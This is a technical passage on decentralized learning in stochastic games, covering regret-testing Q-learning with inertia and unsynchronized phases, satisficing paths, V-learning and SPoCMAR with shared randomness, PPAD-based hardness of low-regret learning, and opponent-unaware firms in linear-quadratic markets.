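If all players keep their policies fixed for long enough, each faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and single-agent Q-learning works again. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, built a rule on this idea, which comes from regret testing. The rule is radically uncoupled, so a player need not know that anyone else exists. Unlike gradient learners in Markov potential games, the players can reach an equilibrium in some games that have no potential function. However, they must all change their policies at the same times.

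### One phase, step by step

Play consists of phases of many rounds. Each player has a base policy, which names one action for each state.

1. In each round, the player takes its base policy's action, except that with a small probability ρ it picks an action at random.
2. After each round, it updates the Q-value of the action it just played, with a step size that shrinks as it repeats that action in that state during the phase.
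3. At the end of the phase, it lists all deterministic policies whose actions come within a tolerance δ of the highest Q-value in every state.
4. If its base policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it still keeps it with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it switches to a policy drawn at random from the list.
5. It resets its table and begins the next phase.

No player changes base policy within a phase, so the other players' action probabilities in each state stay the same. The theorem for a lone Q-learner therefore applies, and in a long phase each player's estimates come close to the true values. The only condition on the game's transitions is that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of joint actions.

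The tolerance δ must be smaller than the smallest gap between two unequal action values, and exploration must be rare enough not to distort these values much. In the climbing game, for players who value only the current payoff, the smallest gap is 1. With δ = 0.5, the proof requires that exploration change no action's value by more than 0.25, which limits the exploration rate ρ to about 1%. The limits on δ and ρ depend on all players' payoffs, so a player unaware of the others can only guess them.

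### Inertia

The chance p of keeping an unsatisfactory policy is the player's inertia. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they use the same door and 0 otherwise, and one's base policy is door A while the other's is door B. During the phase, each learns that the other's door is better. If both switch after every phase, they swap doors forever.

With inertia, they match after the phase if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

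2p(1 − p).

The best value of p is 1/2, as it was for the coins that the robots tossed at the warehouse doors. The learners then need two phases on average to match, compared with about three when p = 0.2. Once they match, both are best-responding and neither changes its action again.

Giving the robots different inertia can help. If one stays put with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because one usually stays and the other usually switches. But robots with the same inertia must draw their random numbers separately, as at the warehouse doors.

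### Why play reaches an equilibrium

In a weakly acyclic game, some sequence of single-player best responses leads from any joint policy to an equilibrium. Suppose for now that the players' estimates are accurate. After each phase, there is some chance that the next player in such a sequence switches to its best response while inertia keeps every other dissatisfied player from switching. If the sequence has at most L steps, the players reach an equilibrium within L phases with at least some fixed positive probability p_min. Players stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, so their joint policy converges to one almost surely.

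The random choice in step 4 matters too. In the version of matching pennies where both players can also leave, play would cycle forever if the loser always turned its coin. If the loser instead chooses at random between its two best responses, it sometimes leaves, and play can then reach the equilibrium.

Real estimates are sometimes wrong. Let e be the probability that any player misjudges its best responses during a block of L phases, and let qₙ be the probability that play is at an equilibrium after n blocks. Then

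qₙ₊₁ ≥ (1 − e) [ qₙ + p_min(1 − qₙ) ].

When p_min is 1%, this bound settles at 99% if e is 0.01%, but at about 50% if e is also 1%. For the bound to be high, mistakes must therefore be much rarer than successful searches, which requires long phases.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that, for any ε > 0, if the phases are long enough, players are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every late phase. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the base policies converge to an equilibrium with probability one. This does not contradict Babichenko's impossibility theorem, because the players keep taking random actions.

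Arslan and Yüksel tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose state indicates, with 70% reliability, whether both players cooperated in the previous round. Each player has four deterministic policies, so there are 16 joint policies, two of which are equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, they cooperate whenever the state indicates that both cooperated in the previous round. Arslan and Yüksel ran 1,000 phases starting from each of the 16 joint policies.

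| Rounds per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

These runs used a tolerance of zero and kept the Q-tables between phases, so they do not quite match the theorem, but they show that phases of moderate length can be enough in a small game.

A second version of the rule covers more games. In each phase, the player evaluates its base policy and one randomly chosen alternative, and considers switching if the alternative is better. The player can therefore leave a cycle of best responses by switching to a policy that is better than its current one but not the best.

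### When one player switches in the middle of another's phase

The phase lengths are the same for everyone, so players who are unaware of each other would still have to start and end their phases together. Suppose each of the two robots that want to match uses phases of 1,000 rounds, but robot 2's phases end 700 rounds into robot 1's. The robots have no inertia, and each judges a door by its average payoff over the phase.

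Robot 1 is at B. Robot 2 spends the first 700 rounds of robot 1's phase at A and then moves to B, so the robots now match. But robot 1's averages are about 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so at the end of its phase it moves to A. During robot 2's next phase, robot 1 spends 300 rounds at B and 700 at A, so robot 2 moves to A. They match again, but 300 rounds later robot 1's phase ends, and it moves back to B because robot 2 spent most of that phase there. This cycle repeats forever, and the robots match only 30% of the time.

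Inertia can end this chase, because the robots stay together if either keeps its door at the right moment. Jason Marden and co-authors, including Arslan, suggested in 2009 that inertia might make a common clock unnecessary in repeated games. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) proved this in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, but they also had to change how players learn.

Shrinking step sizes cause difficulty because old data loses its weight slowly. If a player weights all its data equally and has updated an action's value 1,000 times, it needs 99,000 more updates before the old data's weight falls to 1%. With a constant step size α, the weight of old data after m updates is (1 − α)^m. For α = 0.08, it falls below 1% after 56 updates, however much old data there is. If a player has two actions and explores 5% of the time, it plays the action outside its base policy in 2.5% of rounds,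 so 56 updates to that action's value in a state take about 2,200 visits to the state.

In the robots' case, a constant step size of 0.08 would be enough even without inertia. By the end of its phase, robot 1 has updated its estimate for B about 290 times since robot 2 arrived there, so this estimate is close to 1. It has updated its estimate for A only seven or eight times in that period, but this lowers the estimate to at most about 0.54. Robot 1 therefore stays at B.

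With a constant step size α, however, the estimates never settle. If an action's payoff has a standard deviation of σ, its estimate in a one-state game with no future values to discount keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)), or about 0.2σ for α = 0.08. A smaller step size reduces this noise but makes the player forget more slowly, so it needs longer phases.

### What remains of the clock

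In the 2023 version, each player chooses its own phase lengths, step size, exploration rate, inertia and tolerance. The theorem requires every phase to last between T and RT rounds, with the same T and R for all players. For any ε, if all step sizes are small enough and T is large enough given the step sizes and R, the base policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every late enough time. The guarantee of convergence with probability one does not carry over.

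The lower limit T ensures that the players regularly have time to adjust their estimates. With N players, any N + 1 successive moments at which some phase ends must include two phase ends by the same player. These are at least T rounds apart, so at least one of the N gaps between successive moments lasts T/N rounds or more. During that gap nobody changes policy, and everyone's estimates adjust to the current policies.

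The upper limit RT ensures that each player ends at most R + 1 phases between two of the quiet periods used in the proof, so no player gets too many chances to disrupt the others. The players can still follow a sequence of best responses if one of them makes the right switch once and inertia keeps everyone from switching at all other opportunities.

The bound on this probability shrinks quickly as R grows. Suppose two players have four policies each and an inertia of 0.2. With a common clock, the chance of taking the next step in the sequence is at least 0.2², or 1 in 25. With R = 3, each player may have four opportunities to switch, so the bound falls to 0.2⁸, or 1 in 390,625. T must also grow at least in proportion to the number of players, so a player who does not know how many others there are cannot tell whether its phases are long enough.

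Simulated players did much better than this bound. Yongacoglu and colleagues used a game with two players, two states and two actions, and drew each phase length at random between 5,000 and 15,000 rounds. In one state, the players' costs are low and they do best by choosing the same action. In the other, choosing the same action reduces their immediate costs but makes them likely to stay in that high-cost state, so at an equilibrium they choose different actions there. The players were at an equilibrium in 26% of the 500 trials at the start, 62% after 10,000 rounds and 98% after 40,000, when each player had completed about four phases. Both players had the same step size, exploration rate, inertia and tolerance, so the experiment tested different timing but not the other differences that the theorem allows.

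### Satisficing paths

Deterministic best responses can't lead to an equilibrium in a game like ordinary matching pennies, where players have to randomise. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) studies a looser kind of search. In a satisficing path, a player whose policy is within ε of a best response must keep it. Any other player may switch to any policy, including a worse one.

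Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. The player who wants to match is satisfied and the other is not. If the dissatisfied player switched to its best response, tails, the two would start to cycle. Instead, it can show tails 60% of the time. This earns it 0.2 per round on average, but always showing tails would earn 1, so it is still dissatisfied. The other player would now do better with tails, so it is dissatisfied too. Both are then free to move, so they can go directly to the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time.

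Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that a satisficing path to an ε-equilibrium exists from every starting point in any two-player stochastic game, for any ε above zero. They also proved this for symmetric games with any number of players, in which exchanging the players' actions simply exchanges their payoffs and does not affect the next state. In such a game, two players with the same policy are either both satisfied or both dissatisfied. The proof forms a group of players with the same policy and enlarges it step by step:

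- If the group is satisfied but some outsider is not, the outsider copies the group's policy.
- If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy an outsider's policy.

The process stops if the players reach an equilibrium. Otherwise they all end up with the same policy and are all dissatisfied, so they can all jump to an equilibrium. Two robots that need to separate at the warehouse doors but both choose A are in this position, and independent random draws can send one of them to B.

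The learning algorithm based on this result works for symmetric games. Players estimate how good their policies are during common phases, and dissatisfied players sometimes pick a new policy at random from a finite list. The list includes randomised policies and must be the same for everyone, because otherwise a player might be unable to copy another. If all players follow the algorithm and the phases are long enough, they reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability. The search can be very slow. With two states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, each player has 10,201 policies, and two players drawing at random would pick a particular pair about once in 104 million attempts.

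*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) extends the existence result to every finite one-state game. Its proof first makes as many players dissatisfied as possible, then shows that they can move directly to an equilibrium without making any satisfied player dissatisfied. The result requires randomised policies. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with a single pure equilibrium that players limited to pure actions can't reach from some starting points. Whenever exactly two players are satisfied, the third can become satisfied only by making one of them dissatisfied.

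### Reaching the team optimum

In the climbing game, the original rule may stop at (b, b) instead of the best outcome. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* changes the step at the end of each phase so that a team finds its best joint policy.

Each player scores its base policy by adding up its estimated values over all states. It compares this score with its aspiration level, which is its best score over a fixed number of recent phases, minus a small tolerance. If the score reaches this level, the player best-responds with inertia and tries a random policy with a small probability g. If the score falls short, it tries a random policy with a much larger probability h. Forgetting old scores prevents one lucky estimate from setting a level that the player can never reach again.

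All players benefit from the same joint policies, so they tend to be satisfied together. Suppose n players with K policies each could tell exactly when they were at the optimum. They would leave it with probability at most ng per phase, and find it from elsewhere with probability at least (h/K)ⁿ. The long-run share of phases they spend there is therefore at least

(h/K)ⁿ / [ ng + (h/K)ⁿ ].

In one set of simulations, two players, each with four policies, always picked a random policy when they fell short (h = 1). They had to judge from their scores whether they had succeeded, but their results were close to the bound for players who know whether they have succeeded.

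| Probability g of experimenting when satisfied | Bound for players who know | Share in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 95% |

For the climbing game with g = 0.001 and h = 1, the bound is 98%, so players would spend nearly all their time at (a, a). The method does not scale well to large teams. Ten players with three actions each and one best joint action would need about 59,000 phases on average to find it by random choice. To guarantee that they play it in 90% of phases, g would have to be below about one in five million.

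Players can also use a fixed aspiration level. If it lies between the optimal payoff and all the others, as 9 does in the climbing game, and the phases are long enough, the players converge to the optimum with probability one. But someone has to know enough about the game to set that level.

Both versions use common phases. Yongacoglu and colleagues (2023) write that constant step sizes could remove the need for a common clock in these versions and in the satisficing algorithm, but they prove this only for best responses in weakly acyclic games.

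### Partners that do not wait

A partner with a fixed policy causes no difficulty because it never disturbs a phase. But a partner that runs ordinary Q-learning may change its behaviour in any round, so it has no minimum phase length and none of these theorems covers it.

An opponent can also exploit the phases. In matching pennies, a phase learner that explores 5% of the time shows the side chosen by its base policy in 97.5% of rounds. An opponent who sees the coins can work out this policy within a few rounds and earn about 0.95 per round until the phase ends. The learner then finds that the other side would have been better, and when it switches, the opponent soon follows. Against the same opponent, a learner using Hedge would lose almost nothing per round in the long run. Keeping a policy fixed helps other phase learners estimate their values, but it also gives an opponent thousands of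 rounds to exploit that policy.

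## General stochastic games and shared random numbers

Two shops with limited stock play a stochastic game that need not be zero-sum or have a potential, so the theorems for those classes may not cover it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even in general games with one state, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is a more realistic aim. In repeated games, players approach a coarse correlated equilibrium if each runs any no-regret rule. In general stochastic games, the known fast methods also require players to share random numbers, and agreeing on an algorithm cannot replace this sharing.

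### Why low regret in every state is not enough

Suppose players meet in episodes of H steps, and each player runs a separate no-regret rule in every state. A player may then have regret over whole episodes despite having no regret in any single state.

In the following two-step game, player 1 first chooses up or down while player 2 chooses left or right. Up against left, or down against right, leads to a second state. Any other pair ends the episode with a payoff of 0. In the second state, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 earns 1 if they match. Player 2 plays left and then heads in odd episodes, and right and then tails in even ones.

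If player 1 chooses at random in both states, it reaches the second state half the time and matches half of those times, so it earns 0.25 per episode. Changing its choice in only one of the states gains nothing. But if it always plays up in the first state and heads in the second, it reaches the second state only when player 2 shows heads, so it always matches there and earns 0.5.

Player 1's experience in the second state gives equal weight to episodes that playing up would have reached and those it would have missed. The correct weights depend on the alternative policy and on what the other players were doing at the time. As Yorulmaz and colleagues point out, a learner doesn't know these weights, which keep changing while the other players learn.

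A player could avoid the problem by running Hedge with each whole policy as one action. But with ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, even if each choice depends only on the current step and state. No efficient rule can guarantee low regret against arbitrary opponents in these games. For some years it was not known whether players could all have low regret by using the same efficient rule.

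### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, gave an efficient method in which each player learns alone. For every state s and step h, a player keeps a single value V_h(s) and a separate no-regret rule that chooses its action. The values start as high as possible. After the t-th visit to s at step h, with payoff r and next state s′, the player sets

V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ],  α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t).

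The player then gives r + V_{h+1}(s′) to the no-regret rule as the payoff of the action it played. The bonus β_t shrinks with each visit, so it draws players towards states they have rarely seen. Golowich (2023), in *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, uses a combination lock to explain why the bonus is needed. At each stage of the lock, one of two actions leads to the next stage and the other ends progress. A player who acts at random gets through 20 stages about once in a million episodes.

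Earlier methods kept a value for every joint action, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any player has. If H, S and A are all 10, step payoffs are between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, this is ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the same values and ten players with ten actions each, the bound for an earlier centralised method is 10¹⁶ episodes. V-learning's settings depend only logarithmically on the number of players, so a player needs only a rough upper limit on that number.

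Learning produces a long record of policies, and the players must replay this record in a particular way to play the equilibrium:

1. They all draw the same past episode at random.
2. At each step, they look up the visits to the current state, at that same step, that came before the episode they have drawn. They all draw the same one of these visits, with recent visits more likely.
3. Each player acts according to the policy it used on that visit. They then continue from the episode in which the visit took place.

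The draws use the same weights as the value updates, so apart from the bonuses, V_h(s) estimates what a player earns when everyone replays the record together. Since all players see the state, one random seed sent to everyone at the start of the episode is enough for them to make the same draws. Mao and colleagues simplified the method so that players draw uniformly from a recent stage of learning, but the players still need the common seed. Mao and colleagues stress that players use the seed only after they have finished learning.

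If the players draw separately, the result may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at two crossings in each episode, and while learning they took turns, with driver 1 going at both crossings in odd episodes and driver 2 in even ones. If they draw together, one goes and the other waits at each crossing, and each earns 1 per episode on average. If they draw separately, each earns −2.25 per crossing, as in the repeated game, or −4.5 per episode. If they share the draw only at the first crossing, each earns 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75. A driver could get 0 by always waiting, so neither of the last two cases is an equilibrium.

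In two-player zero-sum games, the players can draw their random numbers separately and still reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. With high probability, each player's learned value is at least what it could earn by best-responding to the other's averaged policy. The two learned values add up to little more than the total payoff available, so neither player can gain much by deviating. This argument doesn't require correlated draws or, unlike the policy-gradient theorem for these games, that play reach the important states often enough by itself.

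### SPoCMAR

If the players know the game, they can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. In that step, each state is a one-round game, so they find an equilibrium for each. The resulting payoffs are the values of those states, and the players use them to solve the step before.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gives an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns such a solution when the game is unknown. SPoCMAR's policy depends only on the current step and state, whereas V-learning's also depends on the states visited earlier in the episode, because each draw depends on the one before. Under SPoCMAR's policy, the players draw a new joint action at every step, so a player learns nothing more from earlier actions about what the others will do next.

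SPoCMAR's players need shared random bits both while they learn and when they play the resulting policy. If each player drew its own bits, the data they learn from would change too.

SPoCMAR's policies may differ from step to step, but in an endless game with discounting, players might prefer a stationary policy, which is the same at every step. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player, one-state game. Their proof uses games in which only one player's action matters in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and a coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard when one player controls all the transitions but both players'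 actions affect the payoffs.

### What a common algorithm cannot supply

If players can share random numbers during play, they can all have low regret. For example, over a million episodes, they could run V-learning for the first 10,000 and replay the result together for the rest. Their regret would then grow only as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that without shared random numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee all players low regret over a polynomial number of episodes. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, two small circuits define an enormous network of paths by computing the next and previous point for any point. Given one end of a path, the task is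 to find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with one state is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

The proof uses a player's ability to infer its opponent's policy by watching it during an episode. Suppose two players of matching pennies have played each of the four pairs of sides in equally many episodes, without randomising within an episode. If an episode has one round, this record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player averages 0 and would also average 0 by always playing the same side. But if an episode has ten rounds and both players repeat their sides throughout, a player who notes its opponent's first side can win the other nine rounds.

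Foster and colleagues apply this to any two-player one-round game with n actions each:

1. They build a stochastic game in which the players repeat the one-round game n times per episode. The state records the last pair of actions.
2. They suppose that an algorithm produces a list of T policy pairs for which both players have low regret.
3. A player who deviates can compare its opponent's actions with the predictions of each policy on the list, and soon forecast them well. The number of rounds it needs grows only with log T, so a million policies take about twice as many as a thousand.
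4. If no pair on the list ever prescribed anything close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, at least one player could profit from these forecasts. It would then have high regret, which contradicts the second step.
5. Some entry on the list must therefore contain an approximate Nash equilibrium, and it can be found by checking every step, state and policy pair.

With ten actions and a million policy pairs, the last step checks a billion candidates. The number of candidates grows only polynomially, so a fast algorithm for achieving low regret would also give a fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium.

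The proof doesn't depend on how the list was produced. A designer who knew the whole game, chose every player's algorithm and ran them all on one computer would still face the same obstacle. A common rule, clock, starting point or assignment of roles therefore doesn't remove it. Shared random numbers remove the obstacle because they let players draw a new joint action together in every round. Each round then needs only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easy to compute.

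V-learning's players therefore cannot all be sure of low regret while they are learning. The theorem does not apply to the joint policy they replay afterwards, because that policy mixes too many policies to list in practice. Foster and colleagues write it as a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) policies, where K is the number of learning episodes, H the number of steps and S the number of states. With 100 episodes, two steps and two states, that is up to 10⁸⁰² policies.

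The two-player theorem covers policies that depend only on the current step and state. If policies can use the whole history of an episode, players could notice a deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues prevent this by adding a third player, the "kibitzer", who advises one of the others on what to play. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would have gained by following the advice, and the advised player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always get at least 0, so the others cannot punish it effectively. It is not known whether the problem remains hard for two players when policies can use the history.

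Another theorem needs no assumption about PPAD. If an unknown game has m players, any algorithm needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with m, even if it has unlimited computing power.

Players can do better under a weaker definition of regret, which compares their results only with policies that ignore the past, but this comparison may miss large gains. Suppose an opponent chooses one of two actions at random and repeats it in the next step. The player gets ½ if the opponent's first action is 1, and another ½ for matching the opponent's second action. Every policy without memory earns ½ on average, but a player who infers the opponent's first action from its own payoff earns ¾. Liad Erez and co-authors gave an algorithm that has low regret in this weaker sense when all players use it. Yorulmaz and colleagues write that the guarantee applies only if players don't affect one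 another's transitions, a restriction that Foster and colleagues do not mention.

### Learning faster at later steps

The hardness theorems do not rule out slower algorithms. In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues published what appears to be the first radically uncoupled algorithm with a sub-exponential guarantee for general stochastic games with discounting. It needs no shared random numbers, and its regret guarantee also covers deviations that use memory.

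Each player runs an optimistic no-regret rule in every state, with a step size that depends on the step h of the episode:

η_h = η₀ T^(−α_h),  α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

With H = 3, T = 1,000,000 and η₀ = 1, the step sizes are about 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25, so players learn 63 times as fast at each later step. Policies at early steps determine how often players reach each later state. Because these policies change slowly, the unknown weights in the regret also change slowly, and players have time to adjust their policies at later steps.

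If all players follow the algorithm, their average regret shrinks like

T^(−3/(3H+1)).

The exponent is small for long episodes because players must learn much more slowly at each step than at the next, but still fast enough at the first step to learn within T episodes. The last column below gives the number of episodes that the theorem requires for an error of 0.1 with two players, two actions each, costs between 0 and 1 at each step, and the most favourable η₀.

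| Steps per episode (H) | Average regret shrinks like | Increase in episodes to cut the error to a tenth | Episodes for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−0.75) | 22 times | about 3,200 |
| 3 | T^(−0.30) | about 2,150 times | about 2 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | T^(−0.097) | about 22 billion times | about 6 × 10⁵⁶ |

With one step, the rate matches the 2015 bound for Optimistic Hedge. With ten steps, the guarantee has no practical value, though players may learn much faster than the bound.

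The table assumes that players see the exact value of every action after each episode. In a second version, they see only the states and their own actions and costs. They keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes, estimate the values and then update. They must also keep exploring and reach every state with at least some fixed probability. In the combination lock, this probability would be tiny. In simulations of four small games, the players' possible gains from deviating shrank in both versions.

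Because of discounting, players can ignore everything after the first 51 steps when γ = 0.9 and the error ε is 0.1. The number of steps that matter grows only with log(1/ε), so for a fixed γ the number of episodes grows roughly like (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential. For two players with two actions each and the same γ and ε, the theorem still requires about 10⁴⁰⁴ episodes.

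### The lower bound after October 2026

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a hardness result for discounted games, but they use a stronger assumption than Foster and colleagues need for their main results. For any fixed discount factor and any polynomial limit on the length of the list, there is a polynomially small error that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

The proof needs the stronger assumption because payoffs late in a discounted game count for little, so it can use only about log n rounds. In that many rounds, a deviating player can learn to forecast its opponent roughly. The list then yields a Nash equilibrium with some fixed error, and a known algorithm finds such an equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. To rule out polynomial time, the proof uses a theorem of Aviad Rubinstein that relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, the path problem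 takes time exponential in the size n of its circuits.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The refutation affects the two forms of the PPAD version differently. Yorulmaz and colleagues state the strict form, in which the time is at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. A path problem whose circuits have n gates can be written as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to n, so the new algorithms refute the strict form if n counts gates.

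Rubinstein's theorem needs only a weaker form of the assumption, which allows the exponent to be smaller than n by logarithmic factors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) still assumes this form. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new 3-SAT bounds no longer give subexponential time in n when a problem needs on the order of n log n variables. They therefore save at most about a logarithmic factor in the exponent, which the weaker form allows.

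Judging from the running times, the lower bound still appears to hold, but the question is unsettled. A 3-SAT algorithm that ran in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute the softer form too.

| Result | What it rules out | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, two players without memory | Low regret in polynomial time | PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms | None |
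| Foster and colleagues, three players with memory | Low regret in polynomial time | The same, including randomised algorithms | None |
| Foster and colleagues, many players in an unknown game | Low regret without exponentially many observations | None | None |
| Foster and colleagues, two players without memory | Even a fixed small error in polynomial time | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD | Unsettled |
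| Yorulmaz and colleagues, discounted games | A polynomially small error in polynomial time | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD | Unsettled |

A subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial one, so the refutation does not undermine the first two results. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) also cites separate evidence that PPAD is hard, a proof by Fleming and co-authors that PPAD problems are hard on average in an idealised model where algorithms can query a random function.

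### Partners who learn or replay differently

Players in V-learning could probably use different no-regret rules, because each player's part of the guarantee rests on its own rules. But they must all record their policies and replay them with the same random draws. If one player instead continued with its latest policy, the others would be replaying their parts of an earlier joint policy that it was no longer following.

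The layered algorithm needs no shared random numbers, but it depends on the other players changing slowly at early steps of the game. Players must also plan for similar numbers of episodes, because their step sizes depend on this number, T. In a three-step game with η₀ = 1, a player who plans for 1,000 episodes uses a step size of about 0.008 at the first step, while a partner who plans for a million uses about half that at the second. The proof requires the opposite, with learning much slower at early steps than at later ones.

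A player who runs the layered algorithm can also have lasting regret when the other player does not run it. If player 2 changed its first choice in every episode of the game with up and down, the layered learner would keep choosing almost at random in both states and earn about 0.25 per episode, although playing up and then heads would earn 0.5.

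## Firms that do not know they have competitors

The hardness results for general stochastic games do not rule out fast learning in games with more structure. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, plus random noise, and each player's costs are quadratic. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) proved that players can reach the Nash equilibrium of such a game even if each fits a model that omits the other players. Firms that make a similar mistake in other pricing models often charge more than the equilibrium price, so being unaware of competitors does not by itself determine whether firms reach the equilibrium.

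### A market with a sticky price

Suppose two firms make the same kettle, and each decides in every period how many to produce. The market price p adjusts gradually to their outputs q₁ and q₂:

pₜ₊₁ = s pₜ + (1 − s)(a − b(q₁ + q₂)) + noise.

Here s is the stickiness of the price, a is the level it would approach if nobody produced, and b is how much each extra unit lowers that level. A firm with cost parameter c earns (pₜ₊₁ − c − q/2)q in each period and wants to maximise its discounted total. The price carries over from one period to the next, so it is the state of a stochastic game.

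Each firm sees only the price and its own output. It doesn't know s, a or b, and it believes that it is the only major producer. Firm 1 therefore believes that

pₜ₊₁ = s′ pₜ + (1 − s′)(a′ − b′q₁) + noise.

This equation leaves out q₂, so firm 1 treats anything its rival does as a property of the market.

### The learning rule

Each firm follows a standard method for a lone learner:

1. It keeps one policy for a whole epoch of many periods. The policy sets output as a linear function of the price, q = −Fp + f, and the firm adds a small random amount in each period.
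2. At the end of the epoch, it uses least squares to predict the next price from the current price and its own output. It uses only the data from that epoch.
3. It computes the linear policy that would be best for a lone firm if the fitted equation were true. If the estimates give no sensible solution, it keeps the previous ones.
4. It starts a longer epoch with smaller random amounts.

Without the random amounts, output would be an exact linear function of the price, and the firm could not separate the effects of the two. Each epoch is about λ times as long as the last, and the random amounts shrink in proportion to the epoch's length raised to the power −ν. With ν = 1/4, an epoch 16 times as long has random amounts half as large. The sum of their squares over the epoch is still four times as large, so the estimates keep improving.

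The rule is radically uncoupled, as regret testing is, but each update uses a fitted model instead of a random search.

### Why the wrong model gives the right reply

During an epoch, firm 2 also keeps its policy fixed, at q₂ = −F₂p + f₂ plus noise. Substituting this into the true price equation gives

pₜ₊₁ = [s + (1 − s)bF₂] pₜ + (1 − s)(a − bf₂) − (1 − s)b q₁ + noise.

This equation has the same form as the one firm 1 believes. Firm 2's average response to the price ends up in the coefficient on the price and in the constant, and firm 2's random amounts look like ordinary market noise.

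In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, a is 60, b is 0.3 and s is 0.2. At the equilibrium, firm 2 produces 0.116p + 9.06. Firm 1's estimates then approach s′ = 0.172, a′ = 55.4 and b′ = 0.290, so it is wrong about all three features of the market. But as long as firm 2 keeps its policy, firm 1's equation correctly predicts the average price after any output firm 1 might choose. The plan that would be best for a lone firm in the market firm 1 estimates is therefore also firm 1's best response to firm 2.

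This best response even accounts for firm 2's later reactions. If firm 1 produces more today, the price falls and firm 2 produces less tomorrow, which helps the price recover. Firm 1 does not know that firm 2 exists, but it has learned that prices recover slightly faster than stickiness alone would allow.

### The theorem and its two rates

If both firms update at the same time, each update is a round of simultaneous best responses with some error. Let eₖ be the distance between the firms' policies and the equilibrium after k updates. Then

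eₖ ≤ ζ eₖ₋₁ + ξₖ,

where ξₖ comes from estimation errors and exploration and shrinks over time. The stability condition is that ζ is below 1, so exact best responses would bring the firms closer to the equilibrium from any policies they are allowed to use. The theorem also requires that each best response be unique, that small estimation errors cause only small policy errors, and that no allowed combination of policies make the price grow without limit.

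Under these conditions, the policies of any number of players converge with probability one to the Nash equilibrium of the game in which all players have full information. Chu and colleagues describe this as the first convergence guarantee for radically uncoupled learning in linear-quadratic games whose common state depends on all players' actions.

Ignoring logarithms, the error after t periods shrinks like t^(−x), where x is the smallest of three numbers:

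ln(1/ζ)/ln λ,  ½ − (the largest ν),  and the smallest ν.

The first reflects how often the firms update, since they complete only about ln t / ln λ updates in t periods. The other two reflect estimation and exploration. If every firm uses ν = 1/4, the best choice for a lone learner, the last two both equal 1/4. There are then two regimes:

- If ζ is at most λ^(−1/4), the error shrinks like t^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long.
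- If ζ is larger, the rate depends on the number of updates. With ζ = 0.95 and epochs that double in length, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 30 trillion times as long. With epochs that grow by only 10%, the same game falls in the first regime.

Firms may choose different values of ν between 0 and ½, but the most extreme choice slows all of them down. If one firm uses 0.1 and another uses 0.4, x is at most 0.1, and reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes ten billion times as long.

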